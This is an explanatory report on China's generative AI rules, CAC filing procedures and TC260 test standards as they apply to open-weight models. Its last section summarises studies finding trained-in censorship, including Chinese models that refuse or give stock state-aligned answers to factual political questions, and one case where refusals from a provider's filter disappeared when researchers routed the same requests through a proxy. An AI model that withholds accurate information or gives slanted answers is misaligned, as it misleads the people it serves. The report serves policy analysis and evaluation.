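# How China's generative AI rules and TC260 standards apply to open-weight model releases

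## The rules, the regulators and the filing procedures

China regulates generative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, mainly as a service offered to the public. It does this through a set of rules from 2023, a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and technical standards for the tests in a filing. Many leading Chinese developers also release their models as open weights, which means they publish the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, although the training data and code may stay private. To work out whose permission it needs for such a release, a Chinese laboratory must first distinguish between publishing a model and offering a service.

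A company that offers a model through a hosted chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model, keeps the weights on its own servers. It can screen what users type, block a reply before it appears, close an account or replace the model with a corrected one. Downloaded weights run on somebody else's hardware, so the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. The download also leaves out any filter that ran as separate software around the model. Chinese rules rely heavily on control that only a host has. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English text of the main rules, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities (Article 14). Providers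 must also run a channel for public complaints (Article 15).

### The regulators and the legal force of their texts

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and the lead agency on generative AI. It released a first draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) contrasts this pace with the several years that a statute can take in the National People's Congress. Six other bodies, including the ministries of industry and public security, issued the rules jointly with the CAC. The official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), is Order No. 15. It carries the names of seven agency heads and took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules rank below a statute but bind every provider within their scope.

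Inspectors can require a provider to explain where it got its training data and how it labelled the data (Article 19). Penalties come first from older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, agencies can warn a provider or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious (Article 21). The April draft also included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,900), but the drafters removed it, according to Library of Congress' *China*, a legal note from July 2023.

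The tests come from a different body, TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China), which writes standards but does not license or punish companies. On 29 February 2024 it issued TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* (the 2024 TC260 document). A formal standard would have required an open call for drafters. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that the committee chose a technical document, which is quicker to produce, because companies urgently needed to know how to comply with the Interim Measures. Companies still helped draft it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI among the drafting organisations, alongside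 a research institute of the police ministry.

TC260 then developed the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (the 2025 national standard), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. GB is short for the Chinese term for "national standard", and the T means that the standard is recommended. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, has no T because it is mandatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard that turns the goals of the Interim Measures into concrete criteria for testing a model before launch.

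A company is not formally required to run the tests, but it would have trouble getting through a filing without them. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires certain providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but does not specify its content, which the TC260 texts supply. Reviewers' practice ties the assessment to those texts. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a practitioners' handbook by 崔, 范 and colleagues from about January 2026, tells applicants to base the assessment report on the Basic Security Requirements. It also notes that Guangdong province expects a bank of test questions covering 31 risks, the same number that the national standard lists. SESEC attributes the duty to follow the 2024 TC260 document to the Interim Measures themselves, which cannot be literally right, since the Measures are seven months older. Zou and Zhang call the document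 "mandatory", which is formally inaccurate but close to its practical effect.

### Who has to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not define the phrase quoted from Article 17 or set a minimum number of users.

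The wording goes back to CAC rules of November 2018 on internet services. USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* (2018) lists the kinds of service the CAC had in mind, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreams and mini-apps. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the rules made such businesses assess their own security when they launched or expanded a service, but placed no new limits on content. Commentators at the China Media Project read the category as covering any internet service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

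A public chatbot clearly fits that description, and practitioners now read it very broadly. 崔 and colleagues advise that a service can qualify as soon as it offers the public information or interaction. They also count a public beta, because its testers are an open-ended group. As advisers rather than regulators, they have reason to be cautious, but the filings support their reading. Tesla's customer-service bot and a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant have both gone through the procedure, though neither has an obvious role in shaping public opinion. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the CAC added Apple Intelligence and six other services that run on the phone itself. So a company that supplies a public service may have to file even when the model runs on the user's device.

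Enforcement has also been broad. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the store's explanation that the apps lacked the necessary licences. 崔 and colleagues report that in 2025 regulators in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without having filed or registered, and gave them a deadline to do so. The Shanghai office of the CAC opened its first penalty cases under the Interim Measures against three websites that had put AI functions back online after being ordered to take them down.

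### Three procedures side by side

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which 解 and 赵 treated as the core of compliance when the rules took effect. The CAC has since created a separate, more demanding procedure under the same article, generative AI filing, which Chinese practitioners often call large-model filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, in which providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office. Applications that call a model already on file have a simpler procedure, CAC registration. The comparison below draws on the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide, and the handbook by 崔 and colleagues.

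| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | CAC registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Providers of recommendation or content-synthesis services with public opinion properties; also firms that supply synthesis technology to such providers | Providers of a public service under Article 17 that runs on their own model, or on a model they have fine-tuned | Providers of a public service under Article 17 that directly calls a filed model, by API or otherwise, without changing it |
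| What they submit | Letter of commitment, account of how the company manages algorithm safety, self-assessment report, text for publication | Filing form, safety assessment report, service agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | Form, evidence of the filed model behind the service, service agreement, keyword list, test questions, test accounts; no safety assessment report |
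| Who reviews it | The central CAC, through a national online system | The provincial CAC office, then the central CAC | The local CAC office |
| What they receive | Algorithm filing number | Generative AI filing number | Launch number |

Algorithm filing and generative AI filing also differ in timing. Under the algorithm rules, a provider files within ten working days after its service starts, which makes the filing closer to a notification, while 崔 and colleagues treat generative AI filing as a condition of launch. In an algorithm filing, the provider mainly discloses how the algorithm works and what it is for, and has to publish part of that information. In a generative AI filing, officials test what the model produces.

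A company that builds on someone else's model can register instead of filing if it sends requests to a filed model and passes the answers on. If it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), 崔 and colleagues hold that it needs its own full filing, even if the original developer has already filed. They list the assumption that the developer's filing is enough among the common mistakes.

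Accounts of registration differ slightly. According to the CAC's notices, local offices carry it out, but according to the handbook, the provincial office sends the papers to the central CAC before the applicant gets a launch number. This registration is unrelated to the commerce ministry's export registration, despite the similar name.

### A generative AI filing from form to number

Under the Guangzhou guide, an applicant starts a filing by getting the form from the provincial CAC office. Beijing's office, according to 崔 and colleagues, first collects information by email, then calls selected applicants in for an on-site evaluation and gives the form only to those that pass.

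The company next fills in a form with the model's name, its functions and intended users, the sources and scale of the training data, the computing resources behind the service, and whether it uses a model already on file. It does its own assessment by checking its data and sampling the model's answers, then writes up the results as the safety assessment report. It also sets up accounts that officials can use to try the product.

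The company provides some test accounts with its moderation rules on and others with them off. Guangdong asks for ten of each. The unmoderated accounts matter for open-weight releases because they show officials something closer to what a person who downloads the model would get. Officials do all this testing through the accounts and an API, and the Guangzhou list of materials does not include a copy of the weights.

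The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own security tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the provincial office forwards the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents and evaluates the technology again. According to 崔 and colleagues, the central CAC also consults the industry and police authorities at this point. An applicant that fails the national review has to start a new filing. One that passes receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes online and the company displays in its product.

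How long filing takes depends on the place and the applicant. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) relays the two-month figure from Beijing's city government, which credited one-to-one guidance for the shorter wait. That average is for a city with 216 filed models and an experienced filing office. The handbook's timetable also allows about five months for data preparation, training and tuning before submission, though a laboratory with a finished model will have done much of that already.

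### What the register records

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registrations for 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals were 302 and 105 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 and 435 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while filings grew by about two thirds. A growing share of the AI products that the Chinese public uses are applications built on a model already on file.

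It is less clear exactly what each entry represents. The CAC counts "services" in its notices, but in July 2025 a deputy director of its network technology bureau spoke of more than 490 "big models" (Cui, 2025). The November 2026 notice also mixes the terms. Companies file services, but an application qualifies for registration by calling a "filed model". In practice, an entry links a service to the named model it runs on, and any live application must show users the model's name with its filing or launch number.

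The distinction hardly matters for a hosted product, but it does for a name like DeepSeek, which refers to a company and a family of downloadable models as well as a service that China Daily cited in April 2025 as an example of a filed one. Institutions that use open weights have started to treat the filing as a property of the model. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, requires a team that fine-tunes an existing model to state whether it obtained the model as free open source and whether anyone has filed it, with the filer's name, the date and the number. In effect, the university is asking staff to look up downloaded weights in a register that the CAC built for services.

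## Deciding whether a release of weights is covered

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, but model weights generate content only when someone runs them. Whether a developer has any regulatory obligations for publishing weights therefore depends on how broadly one reads "service". Neither the Measures nor the TC260 texts have a provision on open weights, so the answer has to come from the scope provisions, the definitions and how regulators have acted.

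### The scope provisions and the definitions

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the mainland public. It also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" (in the translation AGORA reproduces), as long as they have not provided generative AI services to that public. A company can therefore train, test and use a model internally without coming under the Measures.

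The exemption was new in the final text. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, found no such clause in the April draft. The draft would also have made every public service complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch, whereas the final Article 17 requires these only of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, attribute the narrower scope to public comments on the draft in their article *平衡与发展*. They expected it to spare developers much of the compliance work during research and reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

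Article 22 contains the definitions, which the draft also lacked. "Generative AI technology" means models and related technologies that can generate content. A provider is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to provide generative AI services, including "through programmable interfaces and other means". The Measures therefore class a model as technology, and only someone who uses it to provide a service counts as a provider.

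The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) similarly defines a service provider as one that offers generative AI services "in the form of interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." An interactive interface is something like a chat window, and a programmable interface is an API.

### A narrow and a wide reading

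On a narrow reading, a laboratory that uploads weights has supplied technology, not a service. The service begins when somebody runs the model and lets the public send it prompts. The words "other means" and "etc." leave open how a company delivers its service, but it must still be a service that generates content.

Several of a provider's duties fit this reading. A provider has to sign agreements with its registered users (Article 9), protect their inputs and usage records (Article 11), and keep the service stable (Article 13). A laboratory that has only uploaded a file has no registered users, receives no prompts and operates no system to keep stable. The 2025 national standard also fits this reading, because it sets duties for interfaces and for models on users' devices but none for publishing weights. Its drafters must have known about open-weight releases, since they included DeepSeek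 and Alibaba Cloud, which both publish weights.

The wide reading starts from the purpose of the rules. A download page that anyone can open gives the mainland public a means of generating content, and "etc." shows that the list of interfaces is open-ended. The standard's section on on-device models gives this reading some support because it treats a model running on the user's own hardware as part of a service. It requires the provider to activate the service through an official channel, install a module that checks outputs against a keyword library, keep safety logs and push updates whenever the device is online.

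But those duties assume a supplier that stays in contact with the device, and someone who downloads bare weights has no such supplier. The section is better evidence that the rules cover packaged products. A laboratory that offered the public a desktop application containing the weights would probably be providing a service, even if the model ran entirely on the customer's machine.

A live demo changes the position under either reading, because a box on a model page where visitors can type a prompt and get an answer is an interactive interface. If the laboratory runs the demo and offers it to people in mainland China, it is a provider. If the hosting platform or another company runs the model, that company is more likely to be the provider. If the demo runs on servers abroad and breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other Chinese bodies to take technical measures against it. The American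 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads Article 20 as a way to pressure foreign providers, not as direct authority over them, and notes that no provision expressly forbids people in China from using a foreign service.

Published commentary comes close to these readings but doesn't quite adopt either. The Han Kun lawyers' account of Article 2 fits the narrow one, though they were concerned with research and internal use. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes the Chinese rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China. He writes that the government could stop companies from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means", and treats this as a step it has not yet taken. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, comes closest to the wide reading, arguing that the Measures put the same duties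 on everyone from the developer of a model to the company that deploys it. Pi presents this as a drafting defect and does not argue that an upload is a service.

Chinese legal scholars have mostly written about how the law should change. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calls for coordinated work on legal regulation, infrastructure and the governance of developer communities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a more specific scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody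 may publish, such as those that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

Chen would have little reason to propose a filing procedure for ordinary open-source releases if the Measures already clearly required one. According to Cheung and Wang, none of these ideas had been adopted in legislation as of August 2026. There is no known official statement on whether publishing weights is a service. The text better supports the narrow reading, but a laboratory that relies on it risks the CAC interpreting its own rules differently.

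### Enforcement so far

The known penalties concern services running without permission. Besides the cases in Jiangsu and Shanghai, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, by 李 and 徐, describes action by the Chongqing internet regulator in the first half of 2024. The regulator summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without an assessment and filing, and ordered them to stop at once. It gave a similar order to a small studio that had put a ChatGPT service online.

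No penalty for publishing weights alone has come to light. That is weak evidence that publishing is lawful, since regulators may have a power and not use it, or may settle cases privately. Large releases have continued. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open distribution of that model, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2. But officials can tolerate a release without deciding that it needed no filing. DeepSeek and Alibaba also sell access to their models through APIs, so their releases are little guide to how the CAC would treat a laboratory that only publishes weights.

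### A laboratory that only uploads weights

On the better reading, this laboratory does not need a generative AI filing. It may still need an algorithm filing under older rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese regulatory term that largely overlaps with generative AI. These rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, distinguish the service provider from the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology behind a service. Article 19, which 李 and 徐 quote, extends the algorithm filing requirement to both.

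According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Baidu filed ERNIE twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as a technical supporter for its products for business clients. A laboratory whose weights power other companies' public products could arguably be a technical supporter too. The comparison is imperfect, because Baidu deals directly with its clients, while a laboratory may never learn who has downloaded its model. A cautious publisher would ask its provincial CAC office about the algorithm filing.

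### A laboratory that also runs a chatbot or API

Here the laboratory is a provider and must file the service if Article 17 applies. The published procedures add no separate step for uploading the weights. The rules affect the weights indirectly, because a provider's duties begin before launch. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination when a provider designs its algorithms and selects training data, and Article 7 covers pre-training and later tuning. If the laboratory publishes the same model it serves, the released weights were trained under these rules.

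It is less clear whether the rules cover an API sold only to businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that makers of enterprise products may be exempt under Article 2. But Article 22 lists programmable interfaces as one way to provide a service, and an API open to any developer looks much like an offer to the public. Baidu's second filing also suggests that a supplier may have to make an algorithm filing even when all its customers are companies.

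### Another company that serves the public with downloaded weights

Here the deployer is the provider, since the public uses its interface. A Hangzhou court took this view in a copyright case in February 2025. The defendant ran a website where users could generate images with Stable Diffusion, an open-source model, and train small add-on models for particular characters. Some of these add-ons produced images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and the company that held the licence to the character sued.

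The court held that the website's operator was a generative AI service provider. According to 李 and 徐, the operator was not liable for direct infringement, because it took no part in what users uploaded and shared, but it had contributed to the infringement by failing to take reasonable care. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* explains that the court expected this level of care because the operator dealt directly with end users, had adapted the open-source model for specific uses and earned money from the results. The judgment concerns copyright and does not settle who must file, but it puts responsibility on the company that turned the weights into a product.

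The deployer's obligations depend on the weights. If they belong to a filed model and the deployer leaves them unchanged, the official wording suggests that the service needs CAC registration, since the Guangzhou guide also covers services that call the model by "other means" than an API. In about March 2025, 李 and 徐 applied the same test in an article for organisations deploying DeepSeek. Citing the requirements of Shanghai's CAC office, they concluded that such services need registration rather than a full filing.

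Running an unchanged copy on one's own servers fits "other means" well enough, but the guide does not mention self-hosting, and to "call" a model could mean connecting to the system its developer filed, including its moderation software. A deployer should therefore confirm with the provincial office that registration is enough. It should also check that the version it downloaded is the one on file.

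崔 and colleagues read the rules as requiring a separate, full filing for fine-tuned weights, but the rules do not define how much a model can be altered before it needs a new filing. For example, compressing a model to fit smaller hardware changes its weights without new training data, and it is unclear whether officials would still regard the result as the filed model.

The 2024 TC260 document created a further problem for foreign weights. Section 6(a), in CSET's translation, requires a provider that builds its service on a third party's foundation model to use one "that has been filed with the main oversight department". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Under this wording, a promise to file later would not be enough.

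The document does not single out foreign models, but it clearly affected them most. Pi wrote in January 2024 that no foreign company was active in the Chinese market for these services, which left foreign developers with little reason to file. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, published the same day as the document, interpreted the rule as barring unregistered models from public services but still allowing their use in research. It called this "a big deal" because strict enforcement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups building on Meta's Llama 2.

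The 2025 national standard dropped the rule and contains only weaker requirements. A provider should disclose which foundation model it uses, though assessors may skip this item, and it must regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. On paper, the newer text no longer bars a company from using foreign weights in a public service.

Providers cannot safely treat this as permission, because Article 7 of the Measures still requires them to use foundation models with lawful sources. Pi suggests that regulators might use filing records to decide which sources count as lawful. At the least, a company that builds on unfiled foreign weights cannot use CAC registration and would have to submit the service for a full filing. It is unclear how officials have treated such applications since the standard took effect in November 2025.

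### An organisation that uses the weights internally

Article 2 exempts an organisation that deploys a model only internally. 李 and 徐 advise that such a deployment needs neither filing nor registration "for now" (目前暂), which leaves room for the rules to change. The exemption applies wherever the weights come from, so the Measures do not stop a company from using an unfiled foreign model for its own staff. Other laws, such as those on personal information, still apply.

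The difficulty is keeping the use internal. Zhejiang University, for example, has built an assistant on DeepSeek-V3. A tool like that stays within the exemption while only staff and students can use it, but opening it to outsiders would make the university a provider. Peking University's form for campus projects requires each team to state who its users are (only the developers, one department, the whole campus or the public), how people can reach the system from the open internet, and whether the base model is Chinese or foreign.

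| Case | Duty under the generative AI rules | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only uploads weights | No clear duty to make a generative AI filing; possibly an algorithm filing as technical supporter | Laboratory |
| Laboratory also runs a public chatbot or API | Generative AI filing and algorithm filing for the service; no separate step for the upload | Laboratory |
| Another company serves the public with filed weights, unchanged | Probably CAC registration; confirm with the provincial office | Deployer |
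| Another company serves the public with weights it has fine-tuned | Its own generative AI filing | Deployer |
| Another company serves the public with unfiled foreign weights | Generative AI filing, with uncertain prospects; the 2024 TC260 document ruled this out | Deployer |
| Organisation uses weights internally | No filing or registration while outsiders have no access | Organisation, which must control access |

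The rows on public services assume that the service falls under Article 17, as most now do in practice.

### One label for developer and deployer

The third case shows why Pi objects to the single term "provider". Pi's example is a company that builds a public app on ChatGPT through OpenAI's API. Article 4 makes that company responsible for preventing discrimination in the algorithm's design and the choice of training data, although the company controls neither and cannot inspect them. Pi adds that the burden may fall hardest on small firms that adapt a model, while the large developer with the data and computing power escapes it.

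A company that downloads weights is a little better off because it can test and retrain the model, but it still lacks the training data. The 2025 national standard nonetheless requires service providers to filter all training data and keep records of how they collected it, and has no separate track for companies that start from somebody else's weights. Qin Ruibiao's *Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models* (2024), a work of Chinese legal scholarship, makes the related criticism that the Measures grew out of an earlier generation of AI and do not yet suit an industry in which one company builds a large model and others build applications on it.

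Pi would replace the single term with separate duties for upstream developers and downstream deployers, similar to those in amendments proposed at the time to the European Union's AI Act. For instance, developers might have to release a model in stages, starting with security researchers. The older deep synthesis rules made a similar distinction through their category of "technical supporters", and Pi thinks the Measures took a step backwards by dropping it.

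The counterargument is that duties should fall on the deployer that offers a model to the public, because it controls the prompts and answers, while the developer gives up that control once the weights are downloaded. If regulators mainly care about what the Chinese public reads and sees, they lose little by focusing on the company that provides that content. The Hangzhou court reasoned similarly.

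This works well for content that a deployer can filter, but less well for faults that come from training, which only the developer is well placed to prevent. The filing system partly makes up for this weakness. Deployers of a filed model can use the lighter registration procedure, so a laboratory that wants Chinese companies to build on its weights has a commercial reason to get the model filed. But it can only do that by filing a service, so a laboratory that publishes weights and runs no service has no obvious way to get them filed. A company that wanted to offer the model to the Chinese public would then have to go through the full filing itself.

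## What the tests require and what stays in the weights

A laboratory that files a service must show that the model behind it gives acceptable answers. The standard for acceptable answers starts with Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's term for a set of official values such as patriotism and harmony. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the accompanying prohibitions, which include inciting subversion or separatism, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. This wording is too broad to test a model against, so the TC260 texts turn it into a list of risks and a series of tests. Some of the work needed to pass those tests changes the weights, and anyone who downloads the model gets the changed version.

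### The list of risks

Appendix A of the 2025 national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates core socialist values, and it has eight items:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
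- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

The items on subversion, the national image and separatism are political and can cover accurate statements. A factual account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown could count as harming the national image. The items on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence overlap with restrictions in many other countries. "False and harmful information" could belong to either group, depending on who decides what is false.

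The other groups cover more familiar risks: discrimination (nine risks), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (five), violations of personal rights such as privacy (seven), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice (two). In the preface to its translation of the 2024 TC260 document, CSET similarly describes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks, but describes the guidelines for questions about China's political system and history as specific to the country's censored internet.

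Neither version of the list has an item for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The general provisions of the 2024 document did tell providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for uses such as writing malware or making biological weapons, but the 2025 standard has no such passage.

The list of 31 risks was normative in the 2024 document, but the 2025 standard labels it "for Reference". The change makes little practical difference, because a clause in the main text still uses the risks to define a passing answer.

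### From training data to refusals

The checks begin before training. Before collecting data, a provider samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It samples again after collection and discards any source that fails. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, so a foreign news site could fail because of its reporting on China. The provider then filters all the remaining data using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) or human checks. As a result, the model learns little about events that are missing from its data.

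During training, the provider must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. The 2025 standard adds two suggested methods, both of which change the weights. The provider can build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test again. It can also fine-tune the model on examples that annotators have labelled for safety, each of which a reviewer must approve.

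The provider then tests the model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank covering all 31 risks. The qualified rate, the share of answers that contain none of those risks, must be at least 90%, both when people judge the answers and when software does.

In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of questions sampled from a bank of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a bank of questions it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer most of these questions in a way that assessors accept.

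The table gives the sizes and thresholds in CSET's translations of the 2024 document and the 2025 standard.

| Test | Requirement in both texts | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Reject if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy | Drops a separate ban on training with information that China blocks |
| Training data sample | At least 4,000 items checked by hand, 96% clean; at least 10% of the data checked by software, 98% clean | Applies separately to text, images, audio and video |
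| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each discrimination risk; weekly updates | Moves to a reference appendix |
| Content question bank | At least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each risk in those two groups and 20 for each other risk; monthly updates | Must cover every language and type of content that the service supports |
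| Sampled answers | At least 1,000 questions for each method of checking; 90% clean | One software check replaces separate keyword and classifier checks |
| Refusals | Two banks of at least 500 questions; at least 300 sampled from each | Banks must cover every supported language and type of content |

A model could fail every question on the three political items and still meet the 90% threshold. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 150 on those items, or 7.5% of the total, so a model that failed only those would score about 92.5%. The refusal test is stricter. In a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse, at least 60 must concern the same three items, so a sample of 300 would contain about 36. The model can wrongly answer only 15 of the 300, so it has to refuse most of the political ones. These figures assume the smallest permitted banks, and officials also run their own tests,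 so a developer could not safely aim for the minimum.

The 2025 standard also moved the duty to refuse. The 2024 document listed it under measures for providing the service, next to suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. It is now among the requirements for the model's output. The numbers are the same, but the new position makes it harder to argue that a filter alone can handle refusals.

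### Output before filtering

The most important detail for open weights is a note in the 2025 standard that defines model-generated content as original content "directly output by the model" with no other processing. The 90% qualified rate applies to this content, so a developer cannot reach it by putting a filter between the model and the user. The 2024 document had the same note and threshold, so unfiltered testing was already part of the rules when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

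Officials can check this through the unmoderated test accounts that come with a filing, though the Guangzhou guide does not explain how they weigh those results against the moderated ones. If the unmoderated answers are poor, the reliable fix is to change the model.

In a hypothetical test, a developer samples 1,000 answers from its model. Without the company's filter, 930 are clean, and with it, 990 are. The model passes on its unfiltered rate of 93%, and the 99% rate that users of the hosted service get does not count towards the test. Someone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered model, so they would see 70 failing answers to the same questions, compared with 10 for a hosted user.

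If only 880 of the unfiltered answers were clean, the model would fail, even if the filter raised the total to 990. The developer would have to train the model further until at least 20 more unfiltered answers were clean. The download would include the effects of that training but not the filter.

Developers choose test questions to provoke bad answers, so a 7% failure rate in the test does not mean that 7% of ordinary answers are harmful. Assessors judge failure by the Chinese list, so the 70 failing answers could include accurate statements about Chinese politics as well as abuse or leaked personal data.

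The standard's other protections, such as input checks, account suspensions and monitoring staff, are part of the hosting service and are not released with the weights. The keyword list can affect the weights only indirectly, if the developer used it to clean the training data.

### Political questions with and without the host

If the tests lead developers to change the model itself, a downloaded Chinese model should avoid some political subjects even without an external filter. The cleanest check would be to ask the same version of a model the same questions through the developer's service and on a private server. The studies described here don't make that exact comparison, but they do find restrictions in both places.

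Filters on the developer's side are easy to see. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese, to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's API, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions as "high risk" through Moonshot AI's own API, but answered all of them when the researchers sent identical requests to the same company's system through a third-party proxy. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the accompanying text. Since only the route differed, those 20 refusals probably came from a filter and not from the weights.

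The best evidence on the weights comes from a study of R1, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). *R1dacted* reports that R1's censorship persists when someone runs the model privately, where DeepSeek's filter cannot intervene. The researchers collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They removed any that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 also censored 99.57% of these prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Because the study kept only prompts that R1 censored in English, these figures cannot show how often it censors political questions in general.

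R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of the censored English cases it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. On Taiwan, for example, it recited the official position that the island has always been part of China. One would expect such answers from a developer that has to limit both risky content and refusals, although the study does not show that the tests caused them.

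By contrast, the early paper *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) remarks that censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally, but gives no supporting test results. The two accounts may differ because they describe different models. DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models, trained on R1's answers, which are much easier to run on an ordinary computer. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of these models' responses to the same prompts.

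Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also suggest that some political behaviour is in the weights. CAISI measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It ran the weights of DeepSeek V3.1 itself and found agreement rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which had no political test, CAISI warns that results from a developer's API may differ from those it gets on its own servers.

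Testing only in English can miss much of the effect. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factual questions in English refused or steered the conversation when asked in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English but refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese.

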